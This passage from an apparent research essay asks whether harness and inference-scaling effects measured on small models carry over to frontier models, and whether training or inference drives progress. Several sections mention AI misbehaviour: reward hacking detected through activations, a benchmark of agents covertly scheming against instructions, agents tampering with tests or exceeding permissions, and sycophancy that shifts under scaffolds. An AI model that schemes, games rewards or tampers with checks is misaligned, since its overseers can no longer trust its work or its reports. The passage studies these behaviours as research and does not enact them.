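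AISI and Irregular each ran their own private cybersecurity tasks with much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. They compared models from before November 2025 with models released that month. Both groups did better with more budget, but the older models gained less. The newer ones made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget T added about the same number of points to the success rate:

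success rate ≈ a + b·log₂(T)

A 50-fold increase in token budget is about 5.6 doublings. If b were 1 point per doubling for an older model and 4 for a newer one (both values are invented), the increase would add about 6 points to the older model's score and 23 to the newer model's. A researcher who had only the older model would correctly conclude that extra tokens help, but would badly underestimate how much they help the newer model.

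AISI could not measure precisely how much the scaffold and the model each contributed to the improvement. It attributes the difference between model generations at least partly to the models, because they ran with the same type of scaffold. The finding also covers only cybersecurity. Results from METR suggest that such gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks, and McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gains beyond typical budgets on SWE-Bench Pro.

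### Three harnesses on five models

Starace, an independent researcher, preregistered the prediction that stronger models depend less on their harness. If that were true, outside researchers could at least treat a harness effect measured on a weak model as an upper limit for stronger ones. He tested the prediction on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) questions from GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. He planned three attempts at each question.

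The first harness, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting in a single loop. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness.

| Gap between best and worst harness (points) | Level 1, failed runs left out | Level 2, failed runs left out | Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong |
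|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

When failed runs were excluded, the prediction held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank steadily from Haiku to Opus. It failed on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap.

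The size of that gap depends on how the failed runs are counted. Anthropic's API returned an error code that the evaluation software could not read, and about a fifth of Opus's Level 2 runs under the second and third harnesses never finished. The gap is 28 points if the affected runs are left out and 14 if they are counted as wrong. The true gap could be anywhere in between, because runs that failed while fetching a web page may have involved harder questions than the rest.

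ReAct also had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had web search and a text editor. Those two had nearly equal estimated effects for Opus, so most of its gap is between ReAct and the other two, which differ from ReAct in both loop and tools. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the choice of harness might affect models differently when they reason at length.

Small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a harness effect, because subtracting the lowest of three scores from the highest gives a positive number even if the harnesses are equally good. If each score had an independent random error of 3 points, the expected gap would be about 5 points, roughly the gap for GPT-5.5.

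The company behind a model sometimes mattered more than the model's strength. On Level 2, the planner-actor-rater harness beat ReAct by 19 points with Claude Haiku, 22 with Sonnet and 28 with Opus. With Gemini and GPT-5.5 it led by only 6 and 2 points, which could be chance. A researcher who had tested only Claude models would have seen a benefit at all three levels of strength and might have expected the same from other models. An effect can also reverse from one model to another. Planning first gave GPT-5.5 its best Level 1 score, 84.9%, and Haiku its worst, 22.6%.

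### Harnesses that strong models write for weaker ones

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern, in which the weaker model gained the most. They gave a strong "builder" model 195 sample questions with answers and asked it to write a harness for a weaker "target" model. The builder could test the harness on the samples and revise it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on all 3,900 questions from four benchmarks about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

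Five builders each wrote harnesses for two targets, GPT-5.4-mini and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, with three runs per combination:

| Accuracy without and with a harness (%) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| BigToM (what a person believes or does after seeing or missing a change) | 50 → 89 | 49 → 92 |
| Hi-ToM (beliefs about other people's beliefs) | 57 → 73 | 82 → 77 |
| MMToM-QA (goals behind a series of actions) | 41 → 70 | 75 → 84 |
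| MuMA-ToM (several people interacting) | 47 → 71 | 98 → 96 |
| Average | 49 → 75 | 76 → 87 |

The harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by 26 points on average and Gemini's by 11. But Gemini started with fewer errors, and the harnesses removed 46% of them, close to the 51% they removed for GPT-5.4-mini. On BigToM, where both models started near 50%, both gained about 40 points. So a model's starting score on a task predicted its gain better than its general strength did.

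Qian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between the gain and the room for improvement. Some of that correlation is automatic. If the harness answers every question with ordinary code, every target gets the same final score c. A target with starting score b then gains c − b, which is largest when b is lowest. In one run for GPT-5.4-mini, code and fixed rules did answer all the questions, and they scored 87.9%. The builder had put its understanding of the benchmark into a program, and the target model contributed nothing. Across runs, accuracy was higher when code answered more of the questions.

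The study tested only two target models, from different companies, so it cannot establish a trend with model strength. Gemini scored lower with the harness than without it in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where its score without the harness was already high. GPT-5.4-mini never scored lower with the harness. *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories* (2026) similarly finds, in a simplified setting, that once a model can finish the rest of a task by itself, further control by the harness makes it less reliable.

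### Why gains can rise or fall with strength

A harness can do work that the model does badly, as the builders' code did, and this becomes less useful as models improve. It can also let a model use a skill it already has, which can become more useful as models improve. For example, a budget of 50 million tokens is much more useful to an agent that can keep track of its task than to one that loses track after one million. Goemans and colleagues similarly argue that basic aids bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex systems with many steps and tools can bring increasing returns. Their position paper supports this claim with examples instead of measurements.

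The same harness can produce both patterns. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability s. The harness takes over five of the steps and never fails at them. The success rate then rises from s¹⁰ to s⁵, so

gain = s⁵ − s¹⁰

At s = 0.5, the gain is only 3 points, because the model still fails at its own five steps. The gain peaks at 25 points when s is about 0.87, then falls to 5 points at s = 0.99, where the model rarely needs the help. Researchers will therefore see the gain grow with model strength if they test models below the peak and shrink if they test models above it. In either case, they would go wrong by extending the trend far beyond the models they tested.

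Harnesses developed on small models can still be useful on larger ones. *ExpHarness* (2026) trained a harness on one model's experience and moved it to another. When moved from a small model to a large one, the complete harness came closer to the performance of a harness trained on the large model than either of its two main components did alone. Moving a harness from a large model to a small one left a performance gap. MemoHarness also carried over to six other models. Small-to-large transfer helps outside researchers because they can develop a harness on cheap models and pay for a strong model only at the end.

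### Sycophancy, bias and truthfulness with and without a harness

Most of these studies measure whether a model gives correct answers. For alignment research, the more important question is whether a harness changes how a model behaves, and whether it does so in the same way for different models. The largest controlled comparison comes from Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He tested six models on questions about social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and when to refuse a request, and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered directly and under three harnesses:

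- **ReAct** let the model reason in a loop and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
- **The critic** was a second call to the same model, with instructions to look for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The model could then revise its answer once.
- **Map-reduce** had the model split the question into sub-questions and answer each in a separate call that did not show the original question. A final call combined the answers with the original question in view.

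On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. ReAct could change little because models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with detailed records.

The averages hide large differences between models. On sycophancy, the test asked for an opinion after describing a user with strong views, and a model passed if it did not simply agree:

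| Answers that resisted the user's opinion (%) | Direct | Critic | Map-reduce | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

Map-reduce made Llama 4, an open-weight model, much less sycophantic but made Opus 4.6 more sycophantic, and the two effects differed by 35.6 points. A researcher who tested it only on Llama 4 would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of change for Opus 4.6. The critic had a smaller but more consistent effect, improving four of the five models.

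Gringras looked for an explanation in the models' sub-questions. Opus 4.6 repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions in its sub-questions for half of the items, and Llama 4 did so for about a quarter. Opus resisted the user's opinion in 18.7% of the cases where it had repeated these details and in 46.0% of the other cases. He did this analysis after seeing the results, and the two groups of items may differ in other ways. DeepSeek V3.2 repeated these details even more often than Opus but lost only 4.2 points.

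Some apparent changes in alignment come from the test format. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from the sub-questions. On a sample of truthfulness and bias questions, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. In a separate comparison without map-reduce, models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of answers with multiple choice and 53.3% when they answered in their own words. Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% to 75.0% and GPT-5.2 only from 57.1% to 60.0%, so Opus 4.6 looked more sycophantic than GPT-5.2 with multiple choice but less sycophantic in its own words. The two formats also used different grading methods, which may account for part of the difference.

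In one experiment, the effects had the same direction in all six models but differed in size. Each model went through the same four calls, with instructions of varying strength. Telling the models to review their answers aggressively for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models more often answered that a question could not be settled, even when the passage contained the answer. Telling them to review aggressively for common misconceptions raised accuracy on the truthfulness test by 0.4 to 18.7 points. The weakest instructions changed the bias scores by less than 4 points, so the wording mattered more than the extra calls.

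The study's sole author built the pipeline mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out reduced the average effect of map-reduce to 5.6 points. A greater limitation is that the questions called for short answers and gave an agent no chance to exceed its permissions or tamper with a test, which is the behaviour that matters most in a capable agent.

Evidence on that kind of behaviour is thin. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained to behave well under one scaffold may still misbehave under another, but does not measure this. Gringras cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training using human feedback did not prevent misaligned behaviour once the model moved from chat to agent tasks. Neither work shows how a given harness's effect on rule-breaking changes from a small model to a frontier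 one.

### Longer reasoning and the consistency of failures

More computation at inference can also change how a model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate failures that a model repeats from failures that vary between attempts. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal would produce the first kind. They ask the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

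error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance.

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. The first always gets the same tenth of the questions wrong, so all its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0. The second gets each question wrong on one attempt in ten. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, its bias² is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. Asking each question once would not distinguish the two models.

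The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about risky AI behaviour. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. On the science and coding tasks, errors were less consistent in the longer attempts, although shorter and longer attempts were about equally accurate.

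Raising the model's reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence, meaning its failures became more consistent. An attempt may run long because the model was already struggling, which is different from giving the model a larger budget.

Model size also had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. A researcher who tested only easy questions would probably predict the wrong trend for the hardest ones.

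The effects of longer reasoning may also depend on how a model was trained. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) studied models trained with flawed rewards, which can teach a model to collect the reward without doing the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting increased the internal activity associated with this reward hacking, but not in models whose training was entirely benign. Researchers who test longer reasoning only on a well-trained open model could therefore miss a problem in a frontier model whose training was flawed.

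Findings on visible behaviour are mixed. Gringras cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which longer chains of thought made 13 models less safe. In his own check on 200 questions about truthfulness, bias and facts about AI, asking for step-by-step reasoning changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

### How to test whether a result carries over

Premise 3 does not hold as a general rule. The direction of an effect often carries over and its size often doesn't, and in alignment tests even the direction can reverse. Researchers can still check whether a particular result carries over, in five steps:

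1. Fix the mechanism. Every model gets the same prompts, tools, token limits and treatment of old history. Had Starace's three harnesses shared one set of tools, he could have attributed the gaps to the loop.
2. Choose at least three models of different strengths from one family, and add models from other companies. The first group shows a trend with strength, and the second shows whether it is peculiar to the family.
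3. Measure each model M with the mechanism (H1) and without it (H0), and calculate the effect d(M) = S(M,H1) − S(M,H0). Do this separately for capability and for each alignment behaviour, using more than one question format.
4. Predict d for a named frontier model, with a range, and publish the prediction before running that model.
5. Run the frontier model through its API under the same two conditions and compare the result with the prediction.

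Registering a prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing an explanation after they see the data. Starace's results could have supported the claim that harnesses matter less for strong models or the claim that they matter more, depending on the difficulty of the questions. Because he registered his prediction, readers can see that it failed on the harder questions.

Comparing harnesses across models requires questions on which every model's score could rise or fall. Starace also predicted that planning first would help with questions that came with documents, but there were only 16 of these. Haiku answered few of them correctly, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already scored 100% on the Level 2 ones under ReAct, so no harness could have improved those two models' scores there.

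The number of questions limits how small an effect a study can detect. Gringras calculated that with 500 questions per condition, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.8 points from a baseline of 90%. Detecting a fall half that size would take about four times as many questions. A small study often finds no significant difference even when there is one, so that result alone cannot confirm a prediction of no change. Gringras therefore set a margin of 2 points in advance and required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within it. For ReAct, the interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points, so the average effect was real but within the margin.

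Researchers testing for deception also need to separate willingness from skill. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests scheming, in which an agent covertly works against its instructions. It measures how often agents scheme of their own accord and, separately, how well they scheme when given guidance. The models tested include Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which allow a comparison by size, and three closed models. If a harness increased successful scheming only in the stronger models, these separate measurements could help show whether those models had become more willing to scheme or just better at it.

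A modest research budget could cover such a test. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, five models attempting 100 tasks three times each, with and without a mechanism, would cost about $30,000.

Through an API, researchers can only confirm findings about a model's outward behavior. They could check whether a frontier model games its tests more often when it reasons for longer, but they would need the model's activations to look for the internal activity that grew in the reward-hacking study.

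## Which kind of mechanism is likely to drive future gains

Outside researchers would gain little from being able to rebuild inference-time mechanisms if most future progress came from training. Premise 4 is the forecast that inference-time mechanisms will supply a large share of the gains. Some researchers expect inference to contribute more than training, while others expect the reverse. A third view is that the two now depend on each other so much that the question has no clear answer.

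### The case for inference

Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that inference is taking over from pre-training as a source of progress. He cites reports that models much larger than GPT-4 were only modestly more useful, possibly because developers were running out of high-quality training data. OpenAI found that o1 did better on competition maths when it had more computation for each answer.

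Ord also tried to measure how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from reasoning at length. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, on the assumption that Anthropic had trained the first from the second. The calculation has four steps:

1. Plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes, on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
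2. Read off the score that the reasoning model would get with as few tokens as the older model used.
3. Credit the gap between that score and the older model's actual score to reinforcement learning.
4. Credit the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

| Test | Gain at the older model's length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
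| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the further gain took up to 30 times as many tokens, a cost that recurs every time someone uses the model. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the improvement to training and half to longer reasoning. They measured the training half with the model's reasoning mode switched off. Ord's method corrects for the fact that, even in that mode, the model wrote about twice as much as the older one.

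Ord's method has a different weakness. It uses only three of the scores in the four-score design described earlier: the old weights with short answers, the new weights with short answers, and the new weights with long answers. It leaves out the old weights with long answers. Suppose the older model would have gained 5 points on the MATH problems from writing 30 times as much. Training would then be worth 6 points at the short length and 29 at the long one, so 23 of the 34 points gained would come from the interaction between training and answer length. Ord's split assigns all 23 to inference.

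Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long chains of thought productively. His main concern is who pays, since developers can spread the cost of training over all their users but have to pay for each longer answer separately. The 82% figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of the gain requires extra computation per use, but it is much less informative about how much of the gain an outsider could get without the new weights.

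Ord also argues that reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. OpenAI published two charts with o1, each covering roughly a 100-fold increase in compute. Increasing inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The gain from reinforcement learning was about half as large, so Ord concluded that a developer would need about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute.

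Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recommends caution about that figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes depend on only a few points. Small changes in slope also greatly change the compute required, because the slope determines an exponent. With the rounded scores above, reinforcement learning adds 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so a 60-point rise takes 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of about 4,300. If a better algorithm doubled the slope, the factor would fall to about 66. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiment used far less compute than OpenAI's runs.

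Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task, spending more on inference is often more efficient than spending more on reinforcement learning, but it disputes how long the added inference cost will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold per year.

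Other estimates are higher. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found that the inference cost of reaching a given score fell by a median factor of 73 per year across a broad set of benchmarks. When he gave more weight to the better-measured trends and left out one outlier, the factor was 27. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, and it does not necessarily represent the institute's views. All of these estimates may overstate how fast costs fall for real work, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

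Much of the fall in inference cost also comes from training. Developers have trained smaller models to match older, larger ones, and trained models to reason more concisely. Epoch AI's reply therefore weakens Ord's claim about cost, but it also implies that training deserves more of the credit for making long reasoning affordable.

If Ord is right, outsiders can study the main source of progress, but they will often have to wait. Epoch AI gives the example of a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. At the fastest rate it estimates, the cost falls to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slowest rate, it falls to $2,000 after two years. A university group could then run such an experiment many times, but perhaps a year or two after the companies did.

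More inference can also help open models catch up. Goemans and colleagues cite a procedure that let a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights match o3-mini at high reasoning effort. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

Ord expects mixed effects. Open-weight models would be less valuable to users who could not afford to run them for long, and wealthier users would have more capable systems. But if the first system to match people at some job cost more to run than those people were paid, safety researchers could study it before companies deployed it widely.

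All of this assumes that companies use the extra inference to answer customers. They could instead use it to generate training data, as reports suggest OpenAI did with o1 when developing o3. Outsiders would then see only the finished weights, and Ord expects this shift to make the most advanced systems less transparent.

### The case for training

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He cited chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first but later held back progress. Many harnesses contain similar human knowledge, such as a fixed sequence of planning steps or a rule about when to clear the context. By Sutton's argument,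 models should learn these things in training, which would make the hand-written versions unnecessary.

According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), the company built context resets into its software because Claude Sonnet 4.5 rushed to finish as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets had become "dead weight".

The post also reports a test that is close to running new weights with an old procedure. Three models were tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, with the same compaction setup. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% regardless of budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Part of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 may come from the model tier, since Opus models are larger and more expensive. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is cleaner, and there the new weights added 16 points.

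An experiment with Pokémon suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 is much better than Claude Sonnet 3.5 at deciding what to write in its notes. Both models could save notes in a folder. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, two of which held almost the same note on caterpillar-like creatures, and had got no further than the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had only 10 files, including a list of lessons from its own failures, and had won three gym badges.

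The same post also contains evidence for inference-time mechanisms. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results of its own tool calls, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This 16.3-point gain, made without changing the weights, is about as large as the gain from replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6. The same model scored 84% in the compaction test, so the two experiments must have differed in other ways, but the post does not explain the discrepancy. Anthropic sells both the models and the tools for building harnesses, so it has a commercial interest in both findings.

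These results suggest that better models make some parts of a harness unnecessary, while other parts become useful. *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* (Bob, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic post that makes this claim directly. The blog is a weak source, but the claim fits the results above. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, an article from the University of Washington, goes further and argues that the harness becomes the bottleneck as models improve. Suppose a model decides to change one line of a program, but the editing tool changes every matching line. Better reasoning would not prevent the error unless the harness also showed the model what the tool had done.

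Sutton's argument also supports training less than people sometimes assume. He named learning and search as two kinds of method that benefit from more computation. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on searching through possible moves during the game, which is an inference-time mechanism. Sutton's argument therefore counts against hand-built procedures at both training time and inference time, but leaves room for general ones.

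Developers can even apply the lesson to the harness itself. In Meta-Harness, a system by Lee and colleagues (2026) summarised in the online guide *Agent Harness*, a coding agent reads the code, scores and logs of earlier harnesses and writes better ones. One harness it found raised scores on 200 olympiad-level maths problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. The search replaced some of the human design work with computation, but the resulting harness is still an inference-time mechanism.

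The better evidence for training as a source of gains is what models can do without reasoning at length. Epoch AI notes that the amount of reasoning a model can do in a single pass through its network, before writing any intermediate steps, appears to be growing exponentially. This growth does not seem to come from reinforcement learning, and it may require larger models. It suggests that tasks that once needed a long chain of thought will need fewer tokens. The growth is also hard to explain if inference is the main source of progress.

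If training drives most future gains, outside researchers will depend heavily on open-weight releases, and a detailed study of one harness may be out of date within a model generation. The developers of those open models have far less computing power than companies such as Anthropic, which by Epoch AI's count spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Such developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier by using their compute more efficiently, but it is unclear whether they can stay close if the largest training runs keep growing.

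### Exchanging training for inference

Developers can often reach the same score with either a larger training run and short answers or a smaller run and long ones. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques that make this tradeoff possible, including step-by-step reasoning and pruning, which removes some of a model's weights. Their rule of thumb was that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

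Ruiloba Portilla estimated the rate from public results for more recent models. He grouped models by training compute, took the ten highest scores at each level of token use, and compared how many tokens each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. He concluded that training with 10 times less compute requires about 25 times (10^1.4) more inference. However, his token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of only about 14 (10^1.16). Both factors fall within the older range.

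The exchange rate determines when a larger training run pays for itself. Suppose a larger model takes 10^26 operations to train and 10^14 to answer a query. A smaller model takes 10^25 operations to train and, at the rate of 25, needs 2.5 × 10^15 to answer the query equally well. The totals for n queries are equal when

10^26 + 10^14 n = 10^25 + 2.5 × 10^15 n

n = (9 × 10^25) / (2.4 × 10^15) ≈ 4 × 10^10

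The larger model is therefore cheaper overall after about 40 billion queries. A service answering a billion queries a day would reach that point in about 40 days.

This calculation treats a token as equally expensive for both models, which is unrealistic. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. If a developer increases both in the same proportion, a tenfold increase in compute gives about 3.2 times as many weights, and each token then takes about 3.2 times as many operations to generate. The smaller model's extra tokens are cheaper by that factor:

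| Extra tokens for the smaller model | Operations per token | Smaller model's operations per query | Break-even (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 times | Equal | 2.5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^10 |
| 14 times | Equal | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 25 times | 3.2 times higher for the larger model | 7.9 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 14 times | 3.2 times higher for the larger model | 4.5 × 10^14 | 2.6 × 10^11 |

All four rows assume that an operation costs the same in training and in use, every query needs the same quality of answer, and the final run is the developer's only training cost. Counting experiments and failed runs would probably raise the break-even point further. The rows also assume that the smaller model can reach the required quality, and Epoch AI finds that the exchange works only over a limited range, often a few factors of 10.

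A developer who expects n queries can also work out the cheapest balance. If C is the training compute and the inference needed per query is q = kC^(−1.4), where k is a constant, the total is C + nkC^(−1.4). This is lowest when its derivative with respect to C is zero, which gives

C = 1.4 nq

The developer should then use 1.4 times as much compute for training as for all the queries the model will ever answer. With an exponent of 1.16, the ratio would also be 1.16. If the expected number of queries doubles, the best budgets for training and total inference both rise by about a third. So a company that is only minimising costs would put similar amounts into training and inference and increase them together.

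Outsiders do not have to train the models themselves, so if both are available for download, the larger one uses fewer operations from the first query, by a factor of 4.5 to 25 in the table. The smaller model may still be the only one that fits on their hardware.

Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every release period. That number has generally grown with newer models, while the gain per tenfold increase in tokens shows no consistent trend. These plateaus are weaker evidence of a limit than they look, because each curve joins different models and can flatten when the models that write the most are not the best ones. He also left out repeated sampling. McFadyen and colleagues varied each model's token budget separately and found that all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens.

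### The case that they advance together

Training and inference can each make the other more valuable, even though an exchange rate treats them as substitutes. Suppose a model gains b points for every tenfold increase in tokens and can use L such increases before it stops improving, so its total gain from inference is bL. If new training raises b from 5 to 10 and L from 2 to 3, the gain rises from 10 points to 30. Raising b alone would have added 10 points and raising L alone would have added 5, so the other 5 come from raising both. Training caused all 20 extra points in this example, but the model gets them only by writing more tokens.

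There is some evidence that training changes the value of inference in this way. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at low and high reasoning effort. OpenAI released them on the same date, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. He measured the slope for each model as

slope = (score at high effort − score at low effort) / log10(tokens at high effort / tokens at low effort)

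On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's slope was 5.15 times the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, a test of simulated customer service, the smaller model had the steeper slope. In general, the larger model gained more on harder benchmarks, while the smaller one gained as much or more on easier ones. The 5.15 figure is imprecise because each slope comes from only two scores, and a ratio becomes very large when the smaller model barely improves. The pattern still suggests that more training tends to make inference more productive on difficult work, which is where future gains will have to come from.

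An inference-time procedure also affects the weights when developers train on its successful outputs. An observer would attribute the same progress to the procedure if they measured it just before that training, but to the weights if they measured it just after.

This position fits almost any result unless its supporters say how large they expect the interaction to be. Even if the two sources of capability are interdependent, separating them is still useful for working out who can get a gain, because a procedure can spread freely while the weights remain on a company's servers. Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that model capability still limits what any system around the model can do. They accept that many of the best-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, including Google's Big Sleep, the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software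 vulnerability.

In this future, outside researchers could rebuild and improve new procedures, but they would usually underestimate what the procedures can do if they tested them on older models. To keep their results current, they would need regular access to strong new models, through an API or as downloads.

### Evidence that would distinguish the three

Researchers could test the three positions by keeping old models and harnesses and running every model with every harness whenever a new generation appears. They could also look at spending, which offers a rougher test.

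| Observation | If inference leads | If training leads | If they advance together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights with the new procedure | Most of the gain appears | Little of it appears | Some of it appears |
| New weights with the old procedure | Little of the gain appears | Most of it appears | Some of it appears |
| New weights with the new procedure | About the sum of the two | About the sum of the two | Clearly more than the sum |
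| Companies' use of compute | A growing share answers customers | A growing share trains models | Both grow at similar rates |

The published ARC-AGI-3 results include three of the four scores needed for one such comparison. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under the official harness, while GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% under the Standard harness and 98.6% under the Provider Adapter. The missing score is Sol's on the same games with retained reasoning and compaction. Those two settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol would score about 33%.

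The total gain from the old pair to the new one would then be 91 points. With the weights changed first, they account for 55 points and the procedure for 36; with the procedure changed first, the weights account for 66 and the procedure for 25. Training would account for most of the gain in either order, and the procedure for 28% to 40%. The interaction would be about 11 points, and might have been larger if Astra's score had not been so close to 100%. The estimate depends on single runs for Astra and a guess about the missing score, and it covers a benchmark on which memory matters unusually much.

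If other tasks gave similar figures, premise 4 would be roughly right, because a third of a gain is a large share. By the same estimate, someone who had only Sol would still get about 25 of the 36 points the procedure added to Astra. But Sol was OpenAI's previous flagship, and a much weaker model would probably gain less. The forecast therefore helps outsiders most if they can keep using fairly strong models.

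Companies' accounts are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of this went on serving customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If inference at deployment were becoming the main driver of gains, one would expect the share spent on serving customers to rise.

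But the fall may partly reflect a shortage of chips, since Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its supply. Research spending also includes a lot of inference. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, as Olmo 3's did, and researchers use AI agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Epoch AI also finds that the final training runs of released models use only a small fraction of research compute.

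Reported figures for OpenAI's spending also don't show how much inference went into producing training data. Press reports put its 2024 compute spending at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, according to Epoch AI. For 2025, The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives about $19 billion for research and development, which includes more than compute.

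Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of hardware therefore now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work. Cheaper inference makes long procedures more practical, but companies could use the same capacity to generate training examples. Companies' disclosures would be more useful if they divided compute into final training runs, generating answers for training, employees' use of AI, and serving customers.

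### If models keep learning after release

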